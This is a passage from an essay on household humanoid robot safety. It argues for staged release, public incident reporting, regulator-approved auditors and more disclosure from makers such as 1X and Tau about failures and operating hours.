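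Staged release exposes a few people to a robot before many. ZDNet Korea reports that a senior safety engineer at Agility Robotics, whose humanoid Digit works in warehouses, argues that humanoids should start in enclosed work areas, then work alongside trained people, and enter homes last. He leads the ISO project on balancing robots, but his company benefits from the idea that warehouses should come first. His argument is sound for falls and broken joints, which are similar everywhere. A robot can't learn about babies in a warehouse, so it still needs stages within the home. A maker could begin with adult volunteers, then add pets, and allow work near children only after the robot has passed tests with dummies. 1X's decision to start with its employees' homes is sensible, though its staff know the robot far better than most customers will.

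Somebody outside the company needs to see what goes wrong at every stage. Since 2021, the American road-safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, and it publishes the data. There is no equivalent system for household robots. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission generally keeps companies' defect reports confidential unless it takes action or the company agrees to disclosure. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to report accidents in which their products cause death or serious harm to health, but not broken household items, injured pets or near misses.

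Smaller events, such as dropped objects, matter because they happen often enough to measure. A fleet may drop hundreds of objects before one hits a child, so a rise in drops after a software update is an early warning. A useful report would give the software version, who or what was controlling the robot, whether a child or animal was near, whether the robot had called for help, and how many hours the fleet had worked. It should not include video of the household unless the people in it agree.

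Independent auditors can check whether a maker counts incidents honestly, whether its tests match the current software and whether engineers fixed the faults they found, but even a good audit can't make up for too few hours of robot operation. Auditors need access to logs and to robots that the maker hasn't prepared for the audit. A maker that chooses and pays its own auditor may pick a lenient one, so a regulator should approve the auditors.

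A sound case for reliability would combine these methods. The maker should test the robot in simulation and in test homes before supplying it to customers, then release it in stages to limit the harm from problems the tests missed. Public incident data should be used to check whether the predictions were right. After each update, the maker should repeat any tests whose results the change could affect and send the new version to a small group first.

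### What makers have disclosed

Makers have published more about what their robots can do than about how they fail. 1X gives NEO's weight, speed and battery life but does not seem to have published a risk assessment, stopping distances, collision tests with a child dummy or a count of injuries and breakages. Tau has described its operators' safety mode but does not appear to have released figures on how often they use it.

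Some of this silence is understandable. NEO may not have reached a paying customer, so 1X can't yet have a long record from ordinary homes. Publishing early figures would also make 1X look worse than a rival that published none. But 1X already has robots in its laboratory and its employees' homes, and it could report how many hours they have worked, how much of that time a person was controlling them, and what they have dropped. Customers could then see whether the record improves with each release, long before any company reaches 3 million hours.
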